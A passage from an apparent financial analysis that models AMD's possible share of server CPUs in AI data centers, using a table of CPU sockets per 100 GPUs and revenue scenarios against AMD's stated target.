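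The first effect matters more because Nvidia has the larger GPU business. Suppose 90 of every 100 GPUs are in NVL72 racks and 10 are in Helios racks, which is close to the split in the two companies' recent sales.

| CPUs per 100 GPUs | Head nodes only | One CPU per GPU | Two CPUs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's head nodes | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AMD's head nodes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Open to any supplier | 0 | 52.5 | 152.5 |
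| AMD's share if it wins half of the open sockets | 5% | 29% | 39% |
| Share of open sockets AMD needs for half of all | | 90% | 64% |

With one CPU per GPU, AMD's share of CPUs in AI data centers would rise from 5% to 29% if it did as well in the open sockets as it does against Intel today. That is still well below its share of x86 servers, so AMD's share of all server CPUs could fall as AI takes up more of the market, even while its share in AI data centers rises. To supply half of the CPUs in AI data centers at that ratio, AMD would have to win nine out of ten open sockets against Intel, Arm, the cloud companies and Nvidia.

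The example understates AMD's prospects in some ways. It leaves out Nvidia GPUs in ordinary servers and custom accelerators like OpenAI's, and it counts chips, whereas the target is for revenue. If AMD's CPUs cost twice as much as other CPUs, its 29% of chips would bring in 45% of the revenue. But the more expensive chips would have more cores, so customers might need fewer of them.

AMD's sales would benefit much more clearly than its market share. In the example, it sells 2.5 CPUs per 100 GPUs with head nodes alone and nearly 29 at parity, more than eleven times as many. If the market reaches $220 billion and AMD takes only 30% of it, the company would fall far short of its target but still sell $66 billion of server CPUs a year, more than the $60 billion that half the market was worth when Su repeated the target in May.
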